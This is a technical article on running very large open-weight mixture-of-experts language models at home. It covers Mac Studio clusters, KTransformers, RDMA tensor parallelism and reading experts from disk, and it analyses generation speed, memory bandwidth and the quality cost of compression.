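A dense model of R1's size would have been nearly useless on these machines. The processor would have to read all 404 GB for each token, which would limit the M3 Ultra to 2 tokens a second and the $2,000 server to one token every 2.6 seconds. At half those speeds, a 1,000-token answer would take about 16 minutes on the Mac and nearly an hour and a half on the server. Cheap memory let people hold R1 at home, but it ran at a usable speed only because DeepSeek had designed it to use 5.5% of its weights for each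 token. DeepSeek had its own reasons for this design, which also makes a model cheaper to train and serve.

### Splitting a model by layers

Hannun's instructions divide the model by layers. With three Macs, the first might hold layers 1 to 20, the second 21 to 40 and the third 41 to 61. For each token, the first Mac runs its layers and sends the result to the second, which runs its own layers and sends its result to the third. Each result is only a few thousand numbers, so an ordinary network cable can carry it quickly.

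This arrangement adds up the memory of the machines but not their speed. When one person is using the model, only one Mac works at a time. The second can't start before the first has finished, and the first can't begin the next token until the third has produced the current one. If n identical machines each hold an equal share of the B bytes needed per token, and each has bandwidth W, then

time per token = n × (B ÷ n) ÷ W = B ÷ W

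plus the time spent passing results along. The number of machines cancels out. An M2 Ultra reads 800 GB a second, so three of them need about 28 milliseconds to read 22 GB between them. One M2 Ultra would need the same 28 milliseconds if it had enough memory.

EXO's eight Mac minis fit this pattern. Each reads memory at 273 GB a second, so together they have more than two and a half times the bandwidth of an M3 Ultra. But if they worked in turn, they would be only as fast as a single mini with 512 GB of memory, which would have a third of the M3 Ultra's bandwidth. They ran V3 at 5.37 tokens a second, slightly less than a third of the M3 Ultra's speed with R1.

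For this reason Awni Hannun advised a user who was considering linking four 512 GB Mac Studios to link only two. Two have enough memory for the 8-bit weights, and the others would only have added delays. The user asked whether the Macs could instead split each layer and work on it at the same time. Hannun replied in March 2025 that MLX had an early version of this, but that it was too slow to be practical because the machines must exchange results many times for every token. The method became practical once Apple provided faster links between Macs.

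With several users, splitting the model by layers wastes much less. While the second Mac works on one person's token, the first can start on somebody else's. Each person still waits as long for a token, but the group gets more tokens in total.

### KTransformers: experts in memory, the rest on a graphics card

Most home users with a graphics card could fit only a small part of R1 on it. KTransformers, a free program from a Tsinghua University laboratory and the company Approaching.AI, puts on the card all the parameters that the model uses for every token, mainly those of the attention layers and the shared experts. These number 17 billion. The other 654 billion belong to the experts that the router chooses between, and stay in the server's ordinary memory.

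For each layer with experts, the work goes as follows:

1. The card calculates the attention, and the router picks eight of the layer's 256 experts.
2. The card sends the token's intermediate results, a short list of numbers, to the main processor.
3. The main processor runs the eight experts where they are, in the server's memory, while the card runs the shared expert.
4. The card adds up the results and moves on to the next layer.

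The graphics card holds 17 billion of the 37 billion active parameters, so the main processor has to read only about 20 billion for each token, or 12 GB at 4 bits. That takes 55 milliseconds at the 220 GB a second that Chen and colleagues measured, compared with 100 milliseconds for the full 22 GB. A gaming card can read its own 10 GB in about 10 milliseconds.

Older programs kept the experts in ordinary memory and copied them to the graphics card when needed. On the machine Chen and colleagues used, the connection to the card carries at most 32 GB a second, so copying 12 GB for each token would limit the speed to fewer than 3 tokens a second. Running the experts on the main processor avoids this copying.

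The KTransformers developers announced support for R1 on 10 February, three weeks after its release, in *GPT-4/o1-level Local VSCode Copilot on a Desktop with only 24GB VRAM* (2025). The program needed 14 GB of graphics memory and 382 GB of ordinary memory. They tested it with a 500-token prompt, using an RTX 4090D gaming card and a server with Xeon processors.

| Program | Processors | Prompt processing, tokens/s | Generation, tokens/s |
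|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | two | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| KTransformers | one | 54.2 | 8.7 |
| KTransformers | two | 82.9 | 12.2 |
| KTransformers, six experts instead of eight | two | 97.3 | 13.7 |

With one processor, KTransformers generated text almost twice as fast as llama.cpp did with two. A second processor made KTransformers 40% or 29% faster, depending on which of the announcement's figures is used. Using both processors required 1 TB of memory, because this early version kept a copy of the weights for each.

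The setup in the last row changes the model by leaving out the two experts that the router rated lowest. The developers said this did not affect the answers, and their later tests support this claim. When Chen and colleagues dropped two experts from V3, its average score on a set of hard tests stayed the same, while dropping six lowered it by 13%.

The announcement also claimed that a preview version processed prompts up to 28 times as fast as llama.cpp. That figure is again for six experts. With all eight, the preview was about 25 times as fast, but this compares its speed on a 2,000-token prompt with llama.cpp's on a 500-token one. Most of the improvement came from AMX, a set of instructions in recent Intel server processors that multiplies blocks of numbers at once. These instructions suit prompt processing, in which many tokens share each expert. They don't help with generation, for which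 KTransformers switches to simpler instructions.

KTransformers could run R1 without Intel's AMX instructions, although TechNode's *Tsinghua University's KTransformers enables full-powered DeepSeek-R1 with low-cost graphics card* (2025) reported that the whole approach relied on them and so could not work on other makers' processors. In the same week, Osman's *Key Highlights From Running DeepSeek R-1 671B on 14x RTX 3090s* (2025) described running R1 with KTransformers on an AMD processor that has no AMX. It generated 8.2 tokens a second, close to the developers' own result with one processor. Osman's server held 14 graphics cards, but the program needed only 13 GB of graphics memory.

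ubergarm found a similar advantage on another AMD machine, a workstation with 256 GB of memory. Using a version of R1 compressed to about 2.5 bits per weight, KTransformers generated 15 tokens a second and llama.cpp between 7 and 9. Without the recording and replaying of commands, KTransformers was hardly faster than llama.cpp, so much of its lead on this machine came from removing delays. Putting some of the router's experts on the card as well made things worse, because the program then couldn't replay its commands. A buyer would have gained nothing from a bigger card unless they needed it for longer texts.

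A serious hobbyist could afford these machines. MIZU's *DeepSeek R1 on Edge Hardware Benchmark vs Reality* puts the cost of a used Dell server with an RTX 4090 at $3,829. That price includes a separate power supply and a cable to connect the card, which did not fit inside the server.

ubergarm also ran the 2.5-bit version on an ordinary desktop with an RTX 3090 Ti and 96 GB of memory, less than half of what the weights take up. The rest stayed on a fast solid-state drive, and the program loaded parts of it as needed. The desktop still generated 3.2 tokens a second, nearly as many as the $2,000 server. Spreading the model over four drives brought no improvement, because the operating system's way of reading files was the bottleneck. As early as March 2025, then, a home user could run R1 without enough memory to hold it, provided they accepted heavier compression, whose effect on quality depends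 on how carefully it is done.

Chen and colleagues published a fuller comparison that October. They first modified llama.cpp so that it too kept the experts in ordinary memory and everything else on the card. With compressed models, KTransformers was still 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast. They then sped up KTransformers by letting some experts finish late. Normally the card waits for all eight experts before it starts the next layer. Now it waits for only some of them and adds the other results one layer later, which keeps the main processor busy while the card works. This made 16-bit V3 33% faster. Average scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even with six of the eight experts delayed. The method again trades a little fidelity for speed, because the model no longer does exactly the calculation it learned in training.

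### Longer texts and the cache

The speeds in these tests are mostly for short texts. In *Running Deepseek R1 0528 q4_K_M and mlx 4-bit on a Mac Studio* (May 2025), SomeOddCodeGuy tested an updated version of R1 on an M3 Ultra with a prompt of about 11,000 tokens. The model generated 11.2 tokens a second with MLX but only 4.3 with llama.cpp, so the choice between these two free programs could make the model comfortable to use or rather slow on the same Mac.

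Software also determined how much memory a long text needed. Instead of storing full keys and values for every token, DeepSeek's models can store a much shorter list of numbers and compute the keys and values from it. Early in 2025, llama.cpp did not yet do this, and SomeOddCodeGuy saw V3's key-value cache take up 157 GB for a text of 32,000 tokens. With the version of llama.cpp available in May, the cache for a text twice as long took up about 8 GB, more than 35 times less per token.

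In January, Digital Spaceport warned that using R1's full input length of about 160,000 tokens would take roughly 2 TB of memory, and it limited its own server to 16,000. In Hardware Corner's *How Fast is Mac Studio M3 Ultra Running the New DeepSeek V3*, the updated V3 used 466 GB of a 512 GB Mac's memory with a 16,000-token text. By May, 131,000 tokens needed only about 17 GB on top of the weights, so owners of these machines could work with texts eight times as long as in January without buying anything.

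The short cache makes the processor do more arithmetic for each earlier token, which probably explains much of llama.cpp's slowness in the May test. The cache for 11,000 tokens is about 1.5 GB, so reading it adds only 7% to the 22 GB of weights, far too little to account for a speed of 4.3 tokens a second.

### The Raspberry Pi did not run R1

DeepSeek took existing Qwen and Llama models, all much smaller than R1, and trained them further on R1's answers. This method, called distillation, teaches a small model to imitate a large one's way of reasoning, but the small model keeps its size and design, and much of its limited knowledge. Headlines in the last week of January 2025 announcing that R1 could run on a Raspberry Pi were about these smaller models.

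Geerling ran one of these, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 GB of memory. It generated about 1.2 tokens a second. Connecting the Pi to an AMD graphics card raised this to 24, though the card then did nearly all the computation. The model's file is about 9 GB, compared with 404 GB for R1 at the same precision. Geerling told readers that it was "not the same thing" as the 671B model.

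Ollama caused much of the confusion by listing all the distilled models under the name "deepseek-r1". Someone who asked for R1 without specifying a size got a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, as ServeTheHome noticed when looking for the full model. Commenters on Geerling's article complained about the naming. The distilled models write out their steps before answering, and some do well in mathematics, so one commenter went too far in saying that they did not reason at all. But Digital Spaceport considered them far worse than R1, and their speeds can't be used to judge what hardware R1 needs.

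Many people who said in early 2025 that they had R1 on a laptop or phone had one of these models. The download size usually shows whether a model is the real R1. Even Unsloth's most compressed version of the real R1 was 131 GB, while Ollama's default model was less than 5 GB.

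## Trillion-parameter models in 2026 on linked desktops and single laptops

DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits just fits in the memory of a 512 GB Mac Studio, but several later open-weight models are too big for any single Mac. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with one trillion parameters, takes about 560 GB at 4 bits. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, takes 1.42 TB. Some hobbyists have run such models by linking several computers so that all the weights stay in memory. Others have used a single computer, keeping most of the weights on its solid-state drive and reading in the experts needed for each token.

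### Splitting every layer across machines

In January 2025, the linked Macs each held some of R1's layers and worked one at a time, so they were no faster than one Mac with enough memory would have been. Tensor parallelism instead splits every layer across the machines, so they can all work on the same token at once.

Suppose a layer has to multiply the inputs 2 and 4 by the weights 3 and 5 and add the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. One machine can hold the weight 3 and calculate 6, while another holds the weight 5 and calculates 20. They send each other these partial results, and both arrive at 26. In a real layer each machine holds millions of weights, but it still reads only its own share of them. If n machines with bandwidth W split the B bytes needed for a token, then

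time per token = B ÷ (n × W) + number of exchanges × delay per exchange

The machines usually exchange results twice in each layer, once after the attention calculation and once after the experts. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, which makes 122 exchanges for every token.

Each exchange is small. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, has written a free program for running large models on Macs and similar machines. His *DwarfStar* (2026) puts the partial results at 16 to 24 KB. A Thunderbolt cable carrying 50 gigabits a second can move 24 KB in about 4 microseconds. The time the machines take to start and finish each exchange matters more, and on Macs it was far longer than 4 microseconds until late 2025.

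Macs linked by a Thunderbolt cable used to exchange data as they would over a fast network. The sending Mac's processor had to pack each message and pass it through the operating system's network software, and the receiving Mac's processor had to unpack it. In December 2025 Apple added remote direct memory access (RDMA) to macOS 26.2, which lets one Mac read and write another's memory without most of this work. Apple's developer note *TN3205* describes it as a way to build clusters of Macs with little delay between them.

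*1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) gives the delay as 300 microseconds before the change and less than 50 after it. The table applies both figures to Kimi K2 on four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, each of which reads from memory at 819 GB a second. At 4 bits per weight, the processors read about 18 GB for each token.

| Arrangement | Reading weights | Exchanges | Total per token | Ceiling, tokens/s |
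|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Mac holds some of the layers | 22 ms | 1 ms | 23 ms | 43 |
| Each Mac holds part of every layer, 300 µs delay | 5.5 ms | 37 ms | 42 ms | 24 |
| Each Mac holds part of every layer, 50 µs delay | 5.5 ms | 6 ms | 12 ms | 86 |

With the new delay, splitting every layer across the four Macs is faster than letting them take turns. It would have been slower with the old delay, which fits what Awni Hannun of Apple told users in March 2025, that the method was too slow to be practical.

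### Kimi K2 on four Macs

Apple lent Geerling a cluster of four Mac Studios, two with 512 GB of memory at $11,699 each and two with 256 GB at $8,099 each. Weinbach also borrowed the same configuration from Apple, and *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) gives the total price as $39,596. Both ran Kimi K2 Thinking with EXO's software on 18 December, about six weeks after the model's release. Geerling got around 30 tokens a second and Weinbach about 25, with a two-second wait for the first token and a peak power draw below 450 watts.

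Weinbach writes that the model would run at 5 tokens a second over an ordinary Thunderbolt connection. That is 200 milliseconds per token, far more than the 42 milliseconds in the table, so a delay of 300 microseconds can't alone explain the slow speed. The ordinary connection may have slowed the Macs in other ways, or each exchange may have taken several messages. So the fivefold gain is less certain than the 25 to 30 tokens a second that two people reached separately.

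Geerling also compared EXO with llama.cpp, which gives each machine some of the model's layers. On Qwen3 235B, llama.cpp slowed down as Geerling added Macs, while EXO sped up and reached 32 tokens a second on all four.

The cluster was awkward to use. Geerling had to restart each Mac in recovery mode to turn the feature on. Nobody sold a Thunderbolt 5 switch, so every Mac needed a cable to every other one, and four was the most anyone had linked. The pre-release software sometimes failed so badly that Geerling had to restart the whole cluster. Later users had an easier time. The guide *MLX g32 bf16 conversion for TP=2 Mac Studios @20.1 tok/s average* describes running Kimi K2.7 Code, a newer model in the family, on only two Mac Studios at an average of 20.1 tokens per second.

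### Four AMD desktops on an office network

Splitting a model by layers across machines requires only a few messages per token, so it works over cheap cables. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) used this method on four Framework Desktops, small computers with an AMD chip and 128 GB of unified memory each. The four machines ran Kimi K2.5 with llama.cpp over 5-gigabit Ethernet about four weeks after the model came out.

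AMD chose a version of K2.5 that takes up 375 GB, or 3 bits per weight, because the graphics processors could use 480 GB between them. The desktops generated 9.45 tokens a second with a short text and 8.3 with a text of 8,192 tokens. Each machine reads about 256 GB a second, and generating a token requires reading about 12 GB of the model, so the maximum speed is about 21 tokens a second. The desktops reached a little under half that speed, much like the single Macs that ran R1.

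Processing prompts took much longer. AMD measured a wait of 40 seconds for a 4,096-token input, 90 seconds for 8,192 tokens and four minutes for 16,384. These times depended on a way of calculating attention that uses less memory. Without it, the desktops ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens. Silicon Lab's *What to Buy for Local Inference?*, which summarises a video by Sanfilippo, later priced a Framework Desktop at €3,000 to €3,500. At that price, four of them cost about a third as much as the Mac cluster and generate text about a third as fast.

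Sanfilippo measured how much a slow link reduces generation speed when each machine runs some of a model's layers. Two MacBooks running DeepSeek V4 Flash this way generated 25 tokens a second over a Thunderbolt cable, 10.7 over Wi-Fi and 3.6 over the internet, where a round trip took 152 milliseconds. Splitting every layer across both laptops would be impractical over Wi-Fi or the internet. V4 Flash has 43 layers, and a round trip over Wi-Fi took 77 milliseconds. Even if each layer needed only one exchange lasting half a round trip, the laptops would spend 1.7 seconds per token waiting for messages.

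### Muse Spark Open on Apple's M5 Ultra

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token. *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that Meta worked closely with Apple to make it run on the new M5 Ultra Mac Studio. The model needs at least two of these Macs, even with 512 GB of memory in each, and Apple did not plan to release the 512 GB version until the end of the year.

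The same day, Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reported tests of the 4-bit version. Apple ran the model on two Macs in two ways, with half the layers on each Mac and with every layer split between them. It also split every layer across four Macs, which generated over 36 tokens a second with an input of 8,192 tokens.

At 4 bits the processors read about 25 GB per token, and an M5 Ultra reads 1,200 GB a second. A single M5 Ultra with enough memory could therefore generate at most 47 tokens a second, and four could generate nearly 190, ignoring the time spent exchanging data between them. The four Macs did not reach even the single-machine maximum. If one machine achieves about half its maximum, as the M3 Ultra did with R1, then the four Macs were perhaps one and a half times as fast as one with enough memory would have been. Kimi K2 on four M3 Ultras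 gives a similar ratio. Linking Macs is therefore mainly a way to hold a larger model, and the extra speed is modest for the money.

A cluster for Muse is also expensive. Voorhees puts the price of a 256 GB M5 Ultra at more than $11,000, so four cost over $44,000.

Most of these figures come from companies describing their own products. AMD and Apple chose the models, settings and input lengths, and Meta helped Apple prepare its demonstration. The speeds are plausible because they are all well below what the hardware's bandwidth allows, but other choices would have produced worse results. AMD deserves credit for publishing one example, the waits for long inputs.

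### Reading weights from a disk

In 2023 Apple researchers published *LLM in a flash*, a paper on running models that don't fit in memory. In the dense models they used, most of the intermediate numbers in a layer are zero for any given token, so the weights that would multiply them make no difference. Their program predicts which numbers will not be zero and reads only the weights needed for those. It keeps the weights used for the last few tokens, because the next token often needs many of them again. It also stores weights that are used together side by side, since a drive delivers a few large pieces faster than many small ones. According to the abstract, quoted in Macinchem's *Running Qwen3.5-397B on a M3 MacBook Pro* (2026), this allowed models up to twice the size of the memory to run. They ran 4 to 5 times as fast on an ordinary processor, and 20 to 25 times as fast on a graphics processor,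 as they did when the weights were simply loaded as needed.

A mixture-of-experts model suits this method much better than a dense one. Its router selects the experts, so the program doesn't have to predict which weights matter, and each expert is a single block of several megabytes. When ubergarm ran R1 partly from a disk in March 2025, the operating system loaded any weights that weren't already in memory.

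In March 2026 Dan Woods built Flash-MoE, a program designed to read a model's experts from disk. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) describes how Woods gave Apple's paper to Claude Code, a programming agent, and had it run 90 experiments and write the code. Flash-MoE ran Qwen3.5-397B, then a month old, at about 5.5 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. The model's weights took up 120 GB after compression.

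### How a 48 GB laptop reached 5.5 tokens a second

At first sight, the laptop's drive is too slow for 5.5 tokens a second. The model uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. If all 397 billion take up 120 GB, then 17 billion take up about 5.1 GB, and this speed would require reading 28 GB a second. The drive delivers at most 17.5 GB a second.

The project's notes, which survive in fiveangle's copy in *Flashchat*, have the numbers that resolve this. The model has 60 layers with 512 experts each, so at 120 GB each expert takes up about 3.9 MB. The table starts with the 5.1 GB figure and adds one fact at a time.

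| What the program has to read | GB per token | GB/s at 5.5 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 billion active parameters | 5.1 | 28 |
| Only the ten experts per layer that the router picks | 2.3 | 13 |
| Four experts per layer instead of ten | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Only experts that are not already in memory | 0.27 | 1.5 |

More than half of the 5.1 GB is weights that the model uses for every token. These stay in memory and take up 5.5 GB. Woods then cut the number of experts per layer from ten to four. The operating system also keeps recently read files in free memory, about 35 GB on this laptop, so 71% of the experts were already in memory when the program needed them. Storing the experts' weights at 2 bits each had already reduced every figure in the table.

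The drive could easily supply 1.5 GB a second, but the laptop was slowed partly because it alternated between reading and calculating. The drive and the graphics processor share one route to memory, and Woods found that even a little background reading slowed the calculations badly. Small, scattered reads also held the laptop back, because they are much slower than the drive's top speed. In a later version with 4-bit experts, a layer took 4.28 milliseconds on average, including 2.41 milliseconds to fetch four experts.

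We estimate from these timings that fetching the unaltered router's ten experts instead of four would take about 6 milliseconds per layer, bringing each layer to nearly 8 milliseconds and all 60 to about 470. The laptop would then have generated about 2 tokens a second at 4 bits, compared with the 3.9 that Woods measured with four experts.

The notes also list what did not work. The program tried to guess which experts the next token would need and read them early, but the guesses were right only 25% of the time and the program ran 18% slower. Speculative decoding did not help, because each extra token the model checks needs its own experts. Letting the operating system fetch missing pieces, as ubergarm had done, was five times slower than reading whole experts directly.

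### What the shortcuts did to the answers

The 2-bit version put backslashes where quotation marks belonged when it wrote structured data for other programs. Those programs could not read the result, so the model was useless for calling tools. Woods switched to 4-bit experts, which fixed the problem but increased the model's size to 209 GB and reduced its speed to 4.36 tokens a second.

Both versions still used four experts out of ten. According to Claude's write-up, quality fell most sharply at three experts, and 2-bit answers were indistinguishable from 4-bit ones. Willison thought the description of its tests "quite thin", and the fault with quotation marks shows that the tests missed something important. Elsewhere in the notes, the ratings are single words such as "Excellent". When Chen and colleagues dropped two of DeepSeek V3's eight experts, its scores held steady, but dropping six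 lowered them by 13%. Woods's version dropped six of ten, a proportion between those two, so it probably lost some ability, though the tests the project describes can't show how much.

The low precision alone was probably not to blame, and careful rounding matters here as much as it did for R1. In the Hacker News thread *Flash-MoE*, the user tarruda reported running the same Qwen model at about 2.5 bits per weight, entirely in memory, on an M1 Ultra Mac with 128 GB. It scored 88% on the exam MMLU and 82% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Sanfilippo likewise writes that 2-bit versions of DeepSeek V4 call tools reliably when only the routed experts are compressed.

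Another commenter on Hacker News dismissed the approach as impractical and advised someone with a 64 GB Mac to run Qwen3.5-27B instead, a small model that fits in memory. That is sensible advice for everyday use, because the small model would be faster and, at 5 bits, may well beat a large one running without most of its chosen experts.

### Larger models and smaller machines

Other hobbyists adapted the method within days. The table lists the runs from disk in order, with the time since Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team released each model. A dash means no speed was reported.

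| Date, 2026 | Model | Machine | Days since release | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Qwen3.5, 397B | MacBook Pro, 48 GB | about 30 | 5.5 |
| 24 March | Qwen3.5, 397B | iPhone | about 36 | 0.6 |
| 24 March | Kimi K2.5, 1T | MacBook Pro, 96 GB | about 56 | – |
| Late March | Kimi K2.5, 1T | M4 Max Mac, 128 GB | about 56 | 1.7 |
| By 4 June | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6T | MacBook Pro, 128 GB | about 41 | 3–4 |
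| End of July | Kimi K3, 2.78T | MacBook Pro, 64 GB | about 3 | 0.32 |
| September | Kimi K3, 2.78T | MacBook Pro, 128 GB, with three external drives | 36 or more | 1.0 |

Willison collected the three runs from late March. Backlist's *DeepSeek V4 Pro streamed from SSD on a 128GB MacBook* (2026) records the V4 Pro run, and the figure for its speed comes from Silicon Lab. A Framework Desktop, also with 128GB of memory, ran at only 1.6 tokens a second. In his notes, Sanfilippo calls this use of V4 Pro experimental, suitable for "inspection and occasional work".

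Kimi K3 is the hardest case. Bambini's *The WASTE inference engine* describes a program that ran it on a 64 GB laptop about three days after Moonshot released the weights. The developers were this quick because they had started before the release, using a much smaller model from the same family. They still had to change the program when they saw K3's design, and their forecast of 1 to 1.5 tokens a second was three to five times too high.

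K3 has 896 experts in each layer and uses 16 of them for each token. WASTE stores the experts at 3 bits, and each token requires reading about 17 GB of them. The laptop's drive reads 12.8 GB a second, so fetching the experts takes at least 1.3 of the roughly 3 seconds needed for each token. An external drive read only 0.94 GB a second, so fetching the same data from it would take 18 seconds.

Spare memory helps only above a certain amount. A program works through the layers in order, so it returns to the first layer only after reading the experts for all the others. If the memory set aside for experts holds less than one token's worth, the program has overwritten the first layer's experts by then and can reuse almost nothing. Bambini observed this below 17 GB. Woods's laptop had room for more than 20 tokens' worth of experts, so it found 71% of the experts it needed in memory. K3 worked best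 with a total of about 46 GB, because with too much more the operating system began moving other data to the disk.

The compression also makes the weights less accurate. In a discussion on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, WASTE's developers put the average error in the expert weights at 19.4%. They stress that the program's output agrees with a reference calculation to within a few millionths. But weights with errors that large could not reproduce the original model so closely, so the reference must have used the same compressed weights. The check confirms that the program calculates correctly, but it doesn't measure how much worse the compressed K3 is. When the developers tried 3 bits for the parts of the model used for every token, which Moonshot had not trained for low precision, the text became useless.

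The September run kept K3's experts at 4 bits, the precision at which Moonshot released them. The experts for one token take up about 26 GB. A developer posting as Argonautlabs on Hacker News spread all the experts across a MacBook Pro's internal drive and three external ones, and reached 1.0 token a second. One drive gave 57% of that speed, two gave 78% and three gave 92%. The developer used a modified version of a program called Deltafin. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Parameter Kimi K3 Model on a MacBook Pro* puts Deltafin's speed at between one token a second and one a minute, depending on the drives.

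Processing a prompt is especially slow when the model is read from disk, because different tokens need different experts and even a fairly short prompt uses most of the model. Argonautlabs waited 6.3 minutes for K3 to process 512 tokens. The program handled them in groups of 64 and reread many experts for each group, so it read about 9 TB in total from a 1.45 TB model. Reading each expert only once would cut the wait to about a minute, and Argonautlabs was working on this.

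### What more memory buys

These runs support the view that there is no fixed minimum, at least for memory. An earlier version of Sanfilippo's *DwarfStar* notes describes memory as changing from "a hard cutoff" into a "continuous spectrum of speed levels". The table shows how much speed memory adds by comparing the same models in memory and on disk.

| Model | In memory, tokens/s | From disk, tokens/s |
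|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397B | about 20 (M1 Ultra, 128 GB) | 4.4–5.7 (MacBook, 48 GB, four experts of ten) |
| GLM 5.2, 2-bit | 16.8 (two MacBooks, 128 GB each) | 4.8 (one of them) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2-bit | 10–13 (Mac Studio, 512 GB) | 3–4 (MacBook, 128 GB) |
| Kimi K3 | 14.7 (four Mac Studios, 512 GB each) | 0.32–1.0 (MacBooks, 64 and 128 GB) |

GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that takes 188 GiB in this version, gives the most direct comparison between one laptop and two, because Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, used the same MacBooks and software for both runs. In the two-laptop run, the MacBooks split every layer between them over RDMA. Sanfilippo had bet in May that this would not be viable between two Macs, but he had it working by August. The second laptop doubled the cost and made generation 3.5 times as fast. Prompt processing sped up far more, from between 3 and 5 tokens a second to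 94, so a 4,096-token prompt takes 44 seconds on two laptops instead of 14 minutes or more on one.

The K3 figure for four Mac Studios comes second-hand from the software company MindStudio, and that run used a smaller model file than either laptop run did. Even so, the gap between the desktops and the laptops is much wider for K3 than for the other models. K3 uses so many experts for each token that a laptop can keep hardly any of them in memory for the next token.

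The method still requires enough memory for the parts of the model that every token uses, which for K3 means at least 29 GB free. The drive must also have room for the whole file, about 1 TB in WASTE's format. The method does little for dense models. Mistral Medium 3.5, for example, uses all 128 billion of its parameters for every token. At 8 bits, a laptop with 40 GB of the weights in memory would have to read the other 88 GB from its drive for each token, which takes 5 seconds even at 17.5 GB a second.

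Developers have since begun to release models designed to leave part of their weights on disk. Sanfilippo's more recent notes, *ds4*, describe Qwen3.8 Flash Next, which compresses to a 147 GB file. About 102 GB of that is a table of entries for short sequences of tokens. The program reads a few entries at a time straight from the drive, so only 45 GB of weights must be in memory and the model runs on a 64 GB Mac.

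## How much work a slow home machine can do

The home machines in the last two sections ran the largest open-weight models at 0.3 to 36 tokens a second. Whether that is too slow depends on how much text a job needs. The table gives the times for a 10,000-token answer, which is a long piece of reasoning, and for a million tokens, which an agent might write during a large programming job. The times in the last column are for a machine that runs without stopping.

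| Machine and model | Tokens/s | 10,000 tokens | One million tokens | Tokens in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook, Kimi K3 from its own disk | 0.32 | 8.7 hours | 36 days | 10 million |
| MacBook with three external drives, Kimi K3 | 1.0 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days | 32 million |
| $2,000 server, R1 | 4 | 42 minutes | 69 hours | 126 million |
| M3 Ultra Mac Studio, R1 | 17.5 | 9.5 minutes | 16 hours | 552 million |
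| Four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, Kimi K2 | 30 | 5.6 minutes | 9.3 hours | 946 million |

Even the $2,000 server could write about 95 million words a year, roughly the length of a thousand novels. That is about 35 long answers a day, more than most people could check.

Owners disagree about which speeds are bearable. The Hacker News user storus runs DeepSeek's models on a Mac at 6 tokens a second and finds this acceptable because many people read more slowly. Another user objected that a reasoning model writes out its steps before the answer appears, and put the wait for 1,000 tokens at 600 seconds, though at 6 tokens a second it is under three minutes. The objection is fair for a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens, which takes about 28 minutes at that speed.

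### The wait before the first word

These times leave out prompt processing, which depends on arithmetic speed. Home machines that can hold a very large model do arithmetic slowly, so generation speed alone overstates their performance.

In March 2025, SomeOddCodeGuy gave a 4-bit copy of V3 a prompt of 7,200 tokens, or about 5,400 words (*M3 Ultra Mac Studio 512GB prompt and write speeds for Deepseek V3*, 2025). The Mac took 13 minutes to read the prompt and then wrote 902 tokens in under two and a half minutes. Hardware Corner measured a similar wait of 14.8 minutes for 8,001 tokens. The table shows how the wait changed over the next two months on the same kind of Mac. The last row is for the updated R1, which has the same design as V3.

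| Date, 2025 | Program | Prompt, tokens | Time to read it | Reading, tokens/s | Generation, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | llama.cpp | 7,200 | 13.2 minutes | 9 | 6.2 |
| March | MLX | 15,777 | 3.8 minutes | 69 | 5.8 |
| April | llama.cpp, updated | 12,384 | 3.5 minutes | 59 | 6.7 |
| May | MLX | 11,090 | 1 minute | 189 | 11.2 |

Inefficient software caused most of the 13-minute wait. V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, two for each of its 37 billion active parameters. An M3 Ultra performs 26 trillion operations a second, so it could process about 350 prompt tokens a second, ignoring the extra attention work in long texts. In March, llama.cpp reached less than 3% of that speed. By the end of May, MLX reached more than half, so better software can at best roughly halve the remaining wait. An RTX 4090 does about 13 times as much arithmetic per second as the Mac, but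 has far too little memory to hold the model.

Long prompts also slow generation. Hardware Corner found that V3 generated 21 tokens a second in MLX after a 69-token prompt but only 5.8 after the 15,777-token prompt. A 1,000-token reply to the long prompt would take nearly seven minutes, including the time to read the prompt. Generating the same reply at 21 tokens a second would take 48 seconds.

A machine that generates text faster can still finish later if it processes the prompt more slowly. Tom's Hardware gave gpt-oss-120B a 2,048-token prompt on top of a 32,768-token text and had it generate 1,024 tokens. A computer with Nvidia's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, generated fewer tokens per second than an M4 Max Mac Studio, but it finished much sooner and used less energy because it processed the prompt faster.

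A program can avoid some of this waiting by keeping the cache for text it has already processed. In a long conversation, it then has to process only the newest message. An agent that opens a new file at every step saves less time because it still has to process each file.

### Newer Macs and split set-ups

Apple (2026) says that the M5 Ultra processes prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra, while its memory bandwidth is 50% higher. The new chip has extra circuits for multiplying matrices, which speed up prompt processing far more than text generation. In an earlier Apple comparison using gpt-oss-20B, an M5 laptop produced its first token 3.3 times as fast as an M4 laptop but generated the rest only 24% faster.

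Those are the manufacturer's figures, but Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) reports an independent test on a laptop. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, read a 16,000-token prompt at 1,239 tokens a second. V3 has 3.7 times as many active parameters, but the M5 Ultra has twice as many graphics cores as the laptop, so V3 should read roughly 670 tokens a second on it. Multiplying MLX's 189 tokens a second by Apple's claimed fourfold speedup gives about 760. By either estimate, the 15,777-token prompt that took nearly four minutes in March 2025 would take 20 to 25 seconds.

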